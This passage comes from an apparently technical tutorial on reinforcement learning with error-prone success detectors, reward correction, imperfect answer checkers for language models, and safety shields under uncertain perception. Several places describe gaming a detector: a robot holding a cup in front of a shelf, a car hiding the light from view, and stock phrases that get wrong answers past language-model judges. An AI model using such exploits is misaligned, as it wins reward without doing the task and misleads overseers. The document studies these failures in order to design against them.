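A person who watches the same video as the detector may make the same mistake, as the judges of the robot hand did. Checks are more reliable if they use evidence that the agent's trick does not affect, such as a second camera angle or an in-person inspection of the shelf.

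The same principle applies to adding a second detector. Suppose the designer puts a scale under the shelf and gives a reward only if the camera and the scale both indicate success. The scale also misses 10% of successes and gives a false positive on 5% of failures, whichever method the robot uses. If the two detectors' errors are independent, the average rewards become

$$\begin{aligned} \text{A: } & 0.8 \times 0.9^2 + 0.2 \times 0.05^2 \approx 0.65, \\ \text{B: } & 0.1 \times 0.9^2 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.05 \approx 0.12. \end{aligned}$$

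Method A now yields more than five times as much reward as method B, but requiring a positive result from both detectors denies the robot its reward for 19% of its real successes. A second VLM that reads the same camera image and makes the same mistakes would leave the rewards at 0.73 and 0.90. The robot could still trigger the scale by pressing on the shelf with its arm while holding the cup in front of it, so the designer would still need to check some of the accepted attempts in person.

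## Correcting rewards for known error rates

A designer who has measured how often a success detector is wrong can correct the reward for those errors if the error rates stay the same whatever the agent does. The robot that held a cup in front of the shelf broke that condition. A scale with random electrical noise nearly meets it, and the correction then takes only a little algebra.

### What flipped rewards do to the average

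Let $r$ be the true reward, which is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and let $\tilde r$ be the detector's verdict. The false positive rate $e_0$ is the probability that $\tilde r = 1$ when $r = 0$, and the false negative rate $e_1$ is the probability that $\tilde r = 0$ when $r = 1$. (These are 1 minus the specificity and 1 minus the sensitivity.) The average verdict is $e_0$ after a failure and $1 - e_1$ after a success. One formula covers both cases:

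$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = e_0 + (1 - e_0 - e_1)\, r.$$

With $e_0 = 0.1$ and $e_1 = 0.2$, the average is $0.1 + 0.7r$. A policy that succeeds in 60% of episodes earns 0.52 on average, and one that succeeds in 50% earns 0.45. The better policy has the higher average whenever $e_0 + e_1 < 1$. If the rates sum to 1, the verdict carries no information, and if they sum to more than 1, the ranking is reversed.

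The same holds if the detector is run at every step and all episodes have the same length, because $e_0$ adds the same amount to every policy's return. When lengths vary, the agent can increase its return by prolonging the episode. Suppose an episode ends when the robot actually completes its delivery or after 100 steps, whichever comes first. A robot that delivers on step 10 gets an average return of $9 \times 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.7$, while one that does nothing gets $100 \times 0.1 = 10$. Ending the episode when the detector first reports success does not help much, since an idle robot then has a 90% chance of a false success within 22 steps.

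The constant can also make an agent end an episode early. In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2020) used CartPole, a game in which an agent earns 1 for each step it keeps a pole balanced, up to 200 steps. They changed each reward to −1 with a fixed probability. When that probability is 0.7, the average reward is −0.4 per step, so the agent maximizes its noisy reward by dropping the pole as soon as possible. A standard deep Q-learning agent averaged a score of 17.

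### An unbiased estimator

Solving the formula for $r$ gives a corrected reward whose average is the true one:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - e_0}{1 - e_0 - e_1}.$$

For $e_0 = 0.1$ and $e_1 = 0.2$, the corrected reward is $0.9/0.7 \approx 1.286$ for a positive verdict and $-0.1/0.7 \approx -0.143$ for a negative one. The expected reward is $0.8 \times 1.286 - 0.2 \times 0.143 = 1$ for a success and $0.1 \times 1.286 - 0.9 \times 0.143 = 0$ for a failure. The idle robot's expected return falls from 10 to 0, and the expected reward for the delivery is 1 again. In CartPole, the same correction raised the deep Q-learning agent's score from 17 to 186.

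Correcting the reward increases its variance. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the true reward has a variance of 0.25 and the corrected reward has a variance of 0.51, so estimating the success rate with the same precision takes about twice as many episodes. If both error rates are 0.4, the corrected values are 3 and −2, and it takes 25 times as many episodes as with the true reward. Wang and colleagues prove a matching bound for a version of Q-learning, where the number of samples grows by at most a factor of order $1/(1 - e_0 - e_1)^2$.

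Long episodes make this worse. The idle robot's corrected return over 100 steps averages 0, but its standard deviation is 4.3, more than four times the reward of 1 for a delivery. The learning algorithm would need to average about 75 such episodes to get reliably within 1 of zero.

With more than two reward levels, constant error rates can reverse a ranking even in episodes of fixed length. Suppose a robot earns 1 for delivering one cup and 2 for delivering two, and the detector mistakes two cups for none 60% of the time. Two cups then earn 0.8 on average, less than one cup. Wang and colleagues correct the rewards using a *confusion matrix* $C$, which lists the probability of each observed reward for each true reward. If $R$ is the list of possible rewards, the corrected values are $C^{-1}R$. In the example, an observed 2 is replaced by 5. The detector recognizes two cups 40% of the time,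 so delivering two again earns 2 on average. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the noise model to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals.

### Estimating the error rates without true rewards

A designer can measure the error rates on labelled episodes. Wang and colleagues instead estimate them during training by majority vote. The agent records every reward it observes for each state-action pair and takes the most common one as the true reward. It then counts the observations that disagree and pools these counts over all pairs. If an agent delivers coffee to the same office ten times and receives a reward of 1 eight times and 0 twice, it takes 1 as the true reward and counts the two 0s as false negatives.

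The vote works only if the true reward is always the same for a given state and action, since otherwise the agent can't tell a random reward from a random error. The detector must also be right more often than not about each state-action pair. If a brown cupboard sets off the coffee detector on every visit, all the votes agree on the wrong reward, and the estimated error rate there is zero.

In CartPole with a flip rate of 0.3, correcting rewards with estimated error rates worked as well as using the known rates. One agent scored 169 without correction, 199 with known rates and 200 with estimated ones. Estimating the rates relies on repeated observations of the same state, which are harder to find in Atari games because the agent sees images, so Wang and colleagues treated neighbouring frames as one state. At a noise level of 0.3, correction with estimated rates raised the combined score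 on five games by 81%. About 70% of that gain came from one game, Carnival, and the score in Seaquest fell from 409 to 262.

### Imperfect answer checkers for language models

Most of the recent work on flipped rewards concerns language models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model writes several answers to a problem, a checker judges each one, and the model typically receives 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. The only proposition is "this answer is correct", and the checker judges it once, at the end, so false rewards don't accumulate over a longer answer.

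Checkers based on fixed rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, such as 12/36 where the answer key has 1/3. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which over 38% of the answers that such a checker rejected were correct. This figure is a share of the rejected answers, whereas $e_1$ is a share of the correct ones. If the checker accepts 50 of 100 answers, all of them correct, and 19 of the 50 it rejects are also correct, $e_1$ is $19/69$, or 28%. Language models used as judges err instead by accepting wrong answers. The paper cites false positive rates of 35% to 66.8% for answers that open with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

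They propose two corrections, the estimator above and *forward correction*, which needs only the false negative rate $e_1$. Training normally makes an answer more or less likely in proportion to a weight. Forward correction sets that weight to $e_1$ for an accepted answer and $e_1 - 1$ for a rejected one. With $e_1 = 0.2$, these are 0.2 and −0.8, so a correct answer has an average weight of $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$. With a false positive rate of $e_0 = 0.1$, a wrong answer has an average weight of $0.1 \times 0.2 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = -0.7$. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for correct ones. A different $e_0$ would change the size of the average update but not its direction.

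To estimate $e_1$, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck a random tenth of the answers that the rule-based checker rejects. Suppose the checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and the language model judges 15 of the 60 rechecked answers to be correct. Scaling up gives an estimated 150 false negatives among the 600 rejections, so $e_1 \approx 150/(400+150)$, or 27%. The estimate assumes that the checker almost never accepts a wrong answer and that the language model's judgments are correct.

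The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. "Appeals" means the model also gets the reward for answers that the second model accepts.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
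| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The models trained on corrected rewards beat those trained on the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points, though the reason is not obvious. When error rates are constant and each answer gets one verdict, the average update under the uncorrected reward is already in the right direction, because subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average update.

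The usual training algorithm, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), also cancels the estimator's effect. It compares several answers to the same problem by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If the checker accepts half of a group, the normalized rewards are 1 and −1, whether the original rewards are 1 and 0 or the corrected values 1.286 and −0.143. Cai and colleagues recognize this and skip the normalization in their corrected runs. Some of the gain may therefore come from dropping the normalization rather than from using the right error rates. Training on uncorrected rewards without normalization would separate the two effects.

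### How much noise training tolerates

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) presents a simplified model of this kind of training in which the outcome depends on the sign of $J$. $J$ is the sensitivity minus the false positive rate, which equals $1 - e_0 - e_1$. When $J$ is positive, wrong answers disappear over time and noise mostly slows this down, but when $J$ is negative, wrong answers become dominant. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise reproduced the boundary at zero.

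Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found that training tolerated considerable noise. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and, with a fixed probability, inverted every test result for a group of answers. Up to a probability of 20%, the score stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% reached without noise. At 30% it was about two points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially. The experiment was small, with 90 test problems, and the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

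The pattern of errors mattered as well as their rate. The final score was 88.4% without noise. At 10% noise, it was 88.3% when whole groups flipped together and 85.2% when each test result flipped independently. Flipping a whole group reverses the comparison between its answers, but these reversals average out if they are rare enough. Independent errors scramble the comparison within the group. Most of these score differences are based on only one or two runs.

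Artificial noise may harm training less than real errors do, because the program draws new errors each time the model sees a problem. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language-model judges. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then declined while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones.

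In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) argue that training is not robust to noise. Earlier work had reported that a model learned almost as well from answer keys that were all wrong as from correct ones, but Zhu and Kang rechecked those keys and found that at least 16% were right. A model trained only on the wrong keys was 8% to 10% less accurate than one trained on clean data, and no more accurate than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

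Zhu and Kang also tested naturally occurring errors. In a sample of 600 database questions, they had to correct 372 of the reference answers. Models trained on the original answers were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. Forward correction gave no consistent improvement on these questions. It didn't help reliably with artificial noise either, even though they supplied the true error rates.

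Unlike a random flip, a wrong answer key for a problem makes the checker reject the correct answer and accept the same wrong answer every time, so $J$ is negative for that problem however good the average is. No correction based on average rates can fix this, but the model can still improve if what it learns from the other problems carries over.

This explains only part of the disagreement. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports experiments with persistent errors, in which each wrong answer key was the model's most common wrong answer. In most settings, results stayed close to those with clean data when up to 30% of the keys were wrong. Qwen models kept some gains in mathematics and science when 70% were wrong.

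The papers also differ in what they count as tolerating noise. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5% at 10% noise and conclude that there is no safe level, while Plesner and colleagues describe losses of one or two points as small and say that their intervals are consistent with larger ones. The papers still agree on two points useful to a designer. Moderate random noise lowers performance slightly, and errors that recur on the same problems deserve more effort than the average error rate suggests.

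### Why the correction fails inside a reward machine

A mistake about a proposition can change the machine state and every reward after it, whereas an answer checker's mistake affects only one reward. The final reward therefore does not have the same error rate as the detector. Corazza and colleagues note that methods for flipped rewards do not readily apply when rewards depend on history.

The Coffee task shows how far apart the two rates can be. Suppose the coffee detector has $e_0 = 0.1$ and $e_1 = 0.2$, its errors are independent, and the office detector is perfect. The machine pays 1 at the office if the coffee detector has fired at least once. If the agent takes $k$ coffee-free steps on the way, the error rates of the final reward are

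$$e_0' = 1 - 0.9^k, \qquad e_1' = 0.2 \times 0.9^k.$$

The last column applies the estimator with the detector's own rates, 0.1 and 0.2, to that final reward.

| Coffee-free steps | Has coffee | Chance that the machine pays 1 | Average reward after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| 3 | no | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 20 | yes | 0.98 | 1.25 |
| 20 | no | 0.88 | 1.11 |

Without discounting, an agent that wanders for 20 steps and never goes near the coffee machine earns more than one that fetches coffee by a short route. Using $e_0'$ and $e_1'$ would correct the average, but they depend on the route's length, and a task with more propositions would need a separate calculation for every possible history. It is better to use known error rates to update the belief over machine states, as Parac and Ardon's filter does at each step.

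The estimator remains valid if the noise affects only the reward that the machine outputs. For example, a supervisor might judge the whole delivery and press the wrong button at a known rate, while the agent knows the machine state exactly.

### Stochastic reward machines

*Stochastic reward machines* keep the labels exact and make only the rewards random. In Corazza and colleagues' example, an agent has to find equipment, mine gold or platinum, and take the metal to a market for a random payment.

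If the reward machine is known, Q-learning needs no change. Learning the machine is harder because two identical trips may earn rewards of 0.95 and 1, and no ordinary reward machine can reproduce both. JIRP, the exact learner described earlier, timed out on this task as it tried larger and larger machines.

Corazza and colleagues give the learner a bound $\epsilon$ on how far a reward can be from its average. A machine fits a record if every observed reward lies within $\epsilon$ of the machine's average for that transition. When a new record doesn't fit, the algorithm first tries to shift the averages without changing the machine's structure. If that fails, a constraint solver finds the smallest machine that fits all the contradictory records. The algorithm then sets each average to the midpoint between the highest and lowest rewards observed on that transition, assuming symmetric noise.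 The algorithm converges to an optimal policy in the limit.

A simpler method repeats each contradictory episode and averages the rewards. In the mining task, with 20 repetitions per episode, it learned more slowly than the new algorithm. In a farming task where the same sequence of events rarely recurs, it got stuck waiting for even five repetitions, while the new algorithm learned the optimal policy.

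The convergence proof assumes that noise never makes two rewards with different averages indistinguishable, so it doesn't cover success signals that can be flipped. If success and failure can each produce a 0 or a 1, then $\epsilon$ is 0.5, and a one-state machine that gives every label an average reward of 0.5 fits every record. Corazza and colleagues point to the probabilistic machines of Velasquez and colleagues for rewards that take finitely many values.

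### When the error rates depend on the agent

All these corrections assume that the agent can't influence the error rates. In the example of the cup and the shelf, the rates on recorded attempts were $e_0 = 0.05$ and $e_1 = 0.1$. Applying the estimator to the two average rewards gives the correct value of 0.80 for placing the cup carefully. But it gives a perfect score of 1.00 for the exploit of holding the cup in front of the shelf, which succeeds only 10% of the time.

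Cai and colleagues show that the error remaining in such cases is the covariance, among equally correct answers, between the checker's verdict and the direction in which training moves the model. If a stock phrase makes wrong answers more likely to pass, training reinforces the phrase despite the correction.

Forward correction can still work when some error rates depend on the answer's format. In one test, the checker rejected 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45% in unusual ones. Uncorrected training lowered the average score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while forward correction raised it to 31.9%. But the checker accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format, so the model could not get more of them accepted by changing format.

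Error rates can also change simply because the policy changes. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that scores unfinished solutions by their chance of leading to a correct answer. The model was trained on solutions that a strong model had completed. A weaker model was less likely to reach a correct answer from the same unfinished solution, so the scores were systematically too high for it, especially on unfamiliar problems.

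Cai and colleagues update their estimate of $e_1$ throughout training, which lets it track gradual changes in the average rate. But their appeals cover only rejected answers, so detecting an increase in false positives still requires the spot checks of accepted attempts described earlier.

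## Enforcing safety rules when the triggering condition is uncertain

If a car sent to fetch a package fails to detect it, the car can go back and look again, which takes a few extra steps. But if the car breaks the rule "never cross on red", nothing it does later can undo the violation. It therefore has to act before it knows for certain whether the rule applies.

When the agent is uncertain, it should assume that a goal has not been met and that a prohibition applies. For example, it should not count a package as collected until it is fairly sure, and it should treat a traffic light as red until it is fairly sure that it isn't.

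### How much doubt is enough to wait

Let $p$ be the probability that the light is red. Suppose a violation costs 100 and waiting for one step costs 1. Crossing then has an expected cost of $100p$, so the car should wait whenever

$$100\,p > 1, \qquad \text{that is, whenever } p > \frac{\text{cost of waiting}}{\text{cost of a violation}} = 1\%.$$

An agent that acts on the most likely label has a cut-off of 50%, so it crosses at $p = 0.4$ and accepts an expected loss of 40 to avoid losing 1. The same cut-off led the agent in the Traffic Light experiment to reverse through red lights.

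A threshold of 1% requires a very accurate detector. Suppose the light is red half the time and the detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95. When it reports no red light, the probability $p$ that the light is red is still 5%, so the car should wait. A second such report lowers $p$ to 0.3% if the detector's errors are independent, and the car can go. If slush on the lens causes the same miss every time, $p$ stays at 5% no matter how many readings the car takes. To cross after a single reading, the car would need a detector with the same specificity and a sensitivity of just over 0.99.

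The calculation also assumes that one step of waiting resolves the uncertainty. If $p$ stays at 5%, the car waits forever, and after five steps the total penalty for waiting equals the expected penalty for a violation. Taken literally, these penalties imply that the car should have crossed immediately, but few designers would accept that. It is better to give the car another action, such as turning to face the light or calling a person.

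### Limits on violations

People often find it easier to agree on a limit than on a price. The designer can then have the agent maximize its reward among the policies that respect the limit. As Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain, researchers write such limits in several ways that are not interchangeable. Two of them are easy to confuse:

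| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Runs ten red lights in 1% of episodes | Runs one red light in 10% of episodes |
| Expected violations per episode | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of any violation in an episode | 1% | 10% |

Both cars satisfy a limit of 0.1 on expected violations, but only car A satisfies a limit of 5% on the probability of any violation. If every red light that a car runs endangers somebody, the two cars are equally bad and the first limit is the sensible one. If a single violation ruins the mission, car A is a tenth as likely to fail.

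The probability of any violation is never higher than the expected number of violations, so a designer can cap the probability at 5% by capping the expected number at 0.05. This cap is stricter than necessary unless the reward machine ends the episode at the first violation, which makes the two quantities equal. If violations are discounted, the cap no longer guarantees the 5% limit, because later violations count for less. With a discount factor of 0.97, a violation at step 100 counts as only 0.05 of a violation.

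Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train policies under a direct limit on the probability of a safety violation. They prove that if the first policy is safe, later ones stay close to the limit throughout training, with high probability. How close depends on how many episodes the algorithm collects before each update. By their formula, with a limit of 1%, it needs at least 86,000 episodes per update to keep the sampling error within one percentage point with 95% probability. They ran the resulting policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone, but acknowledge that those experiments did not meet all the assumptions of the proofs.

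The method also needs to know which training episodes actually contained a violation. If a detector supplies that information, the limit applies only to *detected* violations, and a car can satisfy the limit by keeping the light out of view.

A limit on the probability of a violation can encourage violations, because once a run contains one, further caution in that run gains nothing. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes controllers that actively cause violations because runs with violations have lower costs. In its simplest environment, a standard controller's unsafe runs had an average cost of 0.96, compared with 16.38 for its safe runs. Optimizing only the runs that obeyed the rule raised the average cost of unsafe runs to 6.85 and barely changed that of safe runs.

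### Shields that use detector probabilities

A *shield* is a separate component that checks the agent's actions against a safety rule and blocks or replaces the dangerous ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early paper on the idea, expresses these rules in temporal logic. It identifies the main drawback as having to supply an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. Such shields treat each action as either safe or unsafe, so they can't represent a 30% chance of red.

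Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, put the detector's probabilities into a small logic program. One rule might be "crossing on red is a violation", and another "an action is safe if it causes no violation". Rules can have probabilities too. In their example, an obstacle is ahead with probability 0.8 and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9, so accelerating is safe with probability $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28$. The shield then reweights the policy $\pi$:

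$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)\; \pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s, a')\; \pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

Suppose the detector gives red a probability of 0.3 and the policy wants to cross:

| Action | Original policy | Probability that it is safe | Product | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cross | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| wait | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The shielded car still crosses 74% of the time, although with the penalties above it should always wait. Its chance of running a red light falls only from 24% to 22%. Yang and colleagues prove that reweighting makes a policy safer on average, but reweighting does not enforce a threshold.

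Most of the caution therefore has to come from training. Yang and colleagues add a penalty of $-\ln P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe} \mid s)$, where $P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe} \mid s)$ is the probability that the shielded policy's next action is safe. In the example, that probability is 0.78, so the penalty is 0.25. The whole calculation is differentiable, so the penalty also changes the original policy. A designer who needs a firm threshold can add one, for example by blocking "cross" when the probability of red is above 1%.

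Yang and colleagues tested the method in two grid games and a car-racing game, using neural detectors that were over 99% accurate. It produced 51% fewer violations than an unshielded agent and 24.5% fewer than a shield that rounds each detector reading to true or false. It also had a slightly higher return than either. They take this as evidence that rounding harms safety even with accurate sensors. However, the advantage over the rounding shield was just as large with perfect sensors, at 25.7%, so most of it probably comes from training through the shield rather than from better handling of noise.

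The shield normally looks one step ahead, so it can act too late for a car that needs three steps to brake. In one of the grid games, looking three steps ahead instead of one cut the normalized violation count from 0.82 to 0.57. At four steps, evaluating the program once took 27 seconds.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia et al., 2026) avoids this cost by learning the probability that a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next junction, will be safe. In a simulated city, an agent that learned these probabilities during training committed 87% fewer violations than an unshielded agent choosing among the same manoeuvres. The sensors in that test were noise-free. With noisy sensors, the method could double count, as described earlier for gold mining, because it multiplies the safety probabilities of the individual steps. If the car is 90% sure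 that a road is open to it, driving five steps along that road is also 90% safe, but multiplying the five probabilities gives $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$.

### Safe steps and safe episodes

A threshold of 1% per crossing doesn't keep the risk of a whole trip low, because the risks add up across crossings, as a detector's false alarms do. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common type of shield, which blocks an action if it is much riskier than the safest alternative, doesn't guarantee any limit on the risk of a whole run.

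They also prove that no shield can guarantee such a limit without interfering with some policy that already meets it. Suppose the limit is 50% and a car is equally likely to reach either of two junctions. A policy that runs the light at only one junction is within the limit, but a policy that runs it at both always commits a violation. The shield observes only the junction that the car reaches, so it can't tell these policies apart in time. It has to forbid running the light at one of the junctions, which interferes with the policy that runs it only there.

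This loss matters little for an ordinary traffic rule, since nobody wants to preserve a policy that runs half the red lights. It matters more for risks that the agent can't avoid entirely. For those, Heck and colleagues suggest shields that track the risk taken so far, or that start strict and permit more as they accumulate examples.

### Sets of labels with a stated error rate

*Conformal prediction* replaces the most likely label with a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, even if the detector's probabilities are badly calibrated. It works as follows:

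1. Collect $n$ labelled images that the detector has not trained on.
2. Give each image a score of 1 minus the probability that the detector assigned to the true label.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the cut-off $\hat q$. Here $\alpha$ is the error rate that the designer accepts.
4. For a new image, keep every label with a probability of at least $1 - \hat q$.

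The resulting set contains the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With 99 images and $\alpha = 0.05$, the cut-off is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the set includes every colour with a probability of at least 0.2. If the detector rates an image as 70% green, 25% red and 5% yellow, the set is {green, red}, and a car that stops whenever the set contains red will stop.

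The guarantee is an average over all images, so, like high per-step accuracy, it can hold even when a rare event is constantly missed. A designer who cares about red lights should therefore calculate the cut-off for red from images of red lights alone.

The calibration images and the new ones must also be *exchangeable*, which roughly means they come from the same source in no particular order. A learning agent easily breaks this condition. Suppose the sets are right for 99% of images taken head-on and 60% of images taken at an angle. If 2% of the calibration images are angled, the sets are right for 98% of them overall. If the agent then learns a route on which 40% of its images are angled, that figure falls to 83%, even though the detector hasn't changed.

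Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, with a shield for a simulated aircraft taxiing by camera. The shield allows an action only if it is safe for every position in the conformal set. But the calibration images came from random positions on the taxiway, while the shield changes which positions the aircraft visits. They therefore did not prove the safety guarantee for the shielded aircraft, and suggested collecting new data with the shield in place and repeating the process.

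Several later papers try to repair the guarantee. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states that a cut-off is valid only for the policy that produced its calibration data. Like *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), it adds a safety margin to the cut-off at each policy update, based on a bound on how much the new policy can change the scores. Someone must supply this bound, which is hard to do for a camera. Another option is to reweight the old images to match the new policy, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) warns that the necessary weights are difficult to calculate for high-dimensional data. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), some other methods guarantee only the long-run average error rate, which does not limit errors just after a car learns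 a new route.

*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* avoids the problem by calibrating on whole environments. Each calibration environment gets one score, for the worst labelling error at any place and time on any path. The guarantee holds whichever path the robot chooses, provided new environments resemble the calibration environments and the sensor covers everything within range. In practice, the researchers checked ten paths in each of 50 environments.

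The robot had to reach a goal while staying four metres away from people but only half a metre from trees. These are the results in 61 simulated environments, with a target success rate of 90% for the first two planners:

| Planner | Missions completed safely | Mean path length |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
| Sets based on the map's own probabilities | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| Most likely label | 65.6% | 48.9 m |

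In a typical failure of the other two planners, the map labelled a person half hidden by trees as "tree". The conformal set for that spot contained tree, person and free space, so the robot using it kept its distance. When the researchers changed the lighting to dusk and dawn and moved the trees, the share of runs in which every set was correct fell from 90% to 80%. The robot still completed 93% of its missions, because many labelling errors didn't affect its path.

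### Bounds on the detector's error rates

In the example with angled images, the error rates at each angle stayed the same and only the mix of angles changed. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) builds on this observation by estimating the detector's error rates separately for each true state. A change of policy doesn't invalidate these estimates, though a change in the weather still can.

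They also account for limited data by using a confidence interval for each error rate. If a detector recognizes all of 100 red lights, for example, the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from 0 to 3.6%. The shield then tracks every belief that fits the intervals and allows an action only if it is probably safe under all of those beliefs. In their worked example, the probability of being in the one state where an action is safe lies between 0.54 and 0.87. The threshold is 0.6, so the shield blocks the action, although an estimate from the middle of each error-rate interval would give 0.73 and allow it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues for intervals when the agent has to learn how its actions affect the world, and finds that shields based on single estimates can violate the safety rule.

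Let $\beta$ be the required probability that the shield would allow an action given the true state, and let $\gamma$ (not the discount factor) be the probability that such an action keeps the system safe for one step. Scarbro and Mangal prove that the system stays safe for $H$ steps with probability at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$, if the intervals contain the true error rates. With $\beta = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 1$, this bound is only 36% for 20 steps, and raising it to 95% would require $\beta = 0.997$.

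They counted how often each shield let the system fail and how often it got *stuck*, meaning that the shield blocked every action. The table gives each shield's results at the setting with the fewest failures:

| Test | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Single estimate | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| | Intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Avoiding obstacles | Single estimate | 16% | 52% | 32% |
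| | Intervals | 6% | 80% | 14% |
| Taxiing, other camera data | Intervals | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| | Conformal sets | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |

The conformal shield fails least in the last test mainly because it almost never lets the aircraft finish. None of these results would be acceptable on a real taxiway, and a better shield can't make up for a camera that leaves the aircraft's position so uncertain. The full interval method was also too slow for the two larger test problems, which had only 82 and 344 states.

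Some temporal logics can express uncertainty within the rule. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes formulas about the robot's probability distribution over positions, which could express a rule such as "always keep the chance of being in the junction on red below 1%". A planner can check that formula exactly, but the result may be wrong if the distribution is inaccurate.

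### Margins for measured quantities

Some conditions involve a number, such as the distance to a stop line. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) writes them as inequalities $\mu(s) \ge 0$ and gives each formula a *margin* that measures by how much the behaviour satisfies it. The margin of "A and B" is the smaller of the two margins, and that of "A or B" is the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.

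Suppose a car must always stay at least 1 metre from the line, and it measures distances of 3.0, 1.8 and 1.4 metres. The margins are 2.0, 0.8 and 0.4 metres, and the rule's margin is the smallest of these, 0.4 metres. If no measurement is off by more than 0.3 metres, the true margin is at least 0.1 metres, so the car must have obeyed the rule. For any STL formula with fixed time limits, the final margin is off by no more than the largest measurement error, because taking minimums and maximums never enlarges an error.

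Most sensors have no firm maximum error, so the chance of breaking the rule at least once grows with the length of the episode. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. If the measured margin stays at 0.4 metres for 100 steps, the chance that the car was too close at least once is 90%. If the margin stays at 0.66 metres, the chance is about 5%.

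In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026), the agent calculates probabilities from margins. For a target region, the probability of being inside might be 0.5 on the boundary, 0.6 at 0.1 metres inside, and 1 at 0.5 metres or more inside. A reward machine then tracks these probabilities, which encourages the agent to stay clear of the boundary. The designer chooses the amount of noise in this calculation, so the method protects against real sensor errors only if somebody has measured them.

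Bozkurt and colleagues have the agent maximize the probability of satisfying the rule instead of the average margin. This is a sound choice because a policy with a higher average margin can break the rule more often. For example, a policy with a margin of +10 in half its runs and −1 in the rest averages 4.5 but breaks the rule half the time. A policy that always achieves +1 has a lower average but never breaks the rule.

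For "never cross on red", STL margins can handle errors in the car's position but not in the light's colour, because a detector that mistakes red for green isn't off by a small distance. Using the classifier's score as $\mu$ wouldn't fix this, since a convincing lookalike would have a large margin. Uncertainty about the colour still needs a probability threshold or a set of labels.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

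Good task performance is not evidence of safety. In a grid world with lava, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an unshielded agent that earned a reasonable reward and went on breaking the rule throughout training. Before anyone puts such an agent to use, a reviewer should ask for:

- The costs or the limit behind each safety threshold, and whether the limit applies to a step, an episode or an average.
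- The detector's miss rate when the forbidden condition is present, with a confidence interval, from episodes that the *final* policy produced. If the developers retrain the policy, they need to measure it again.
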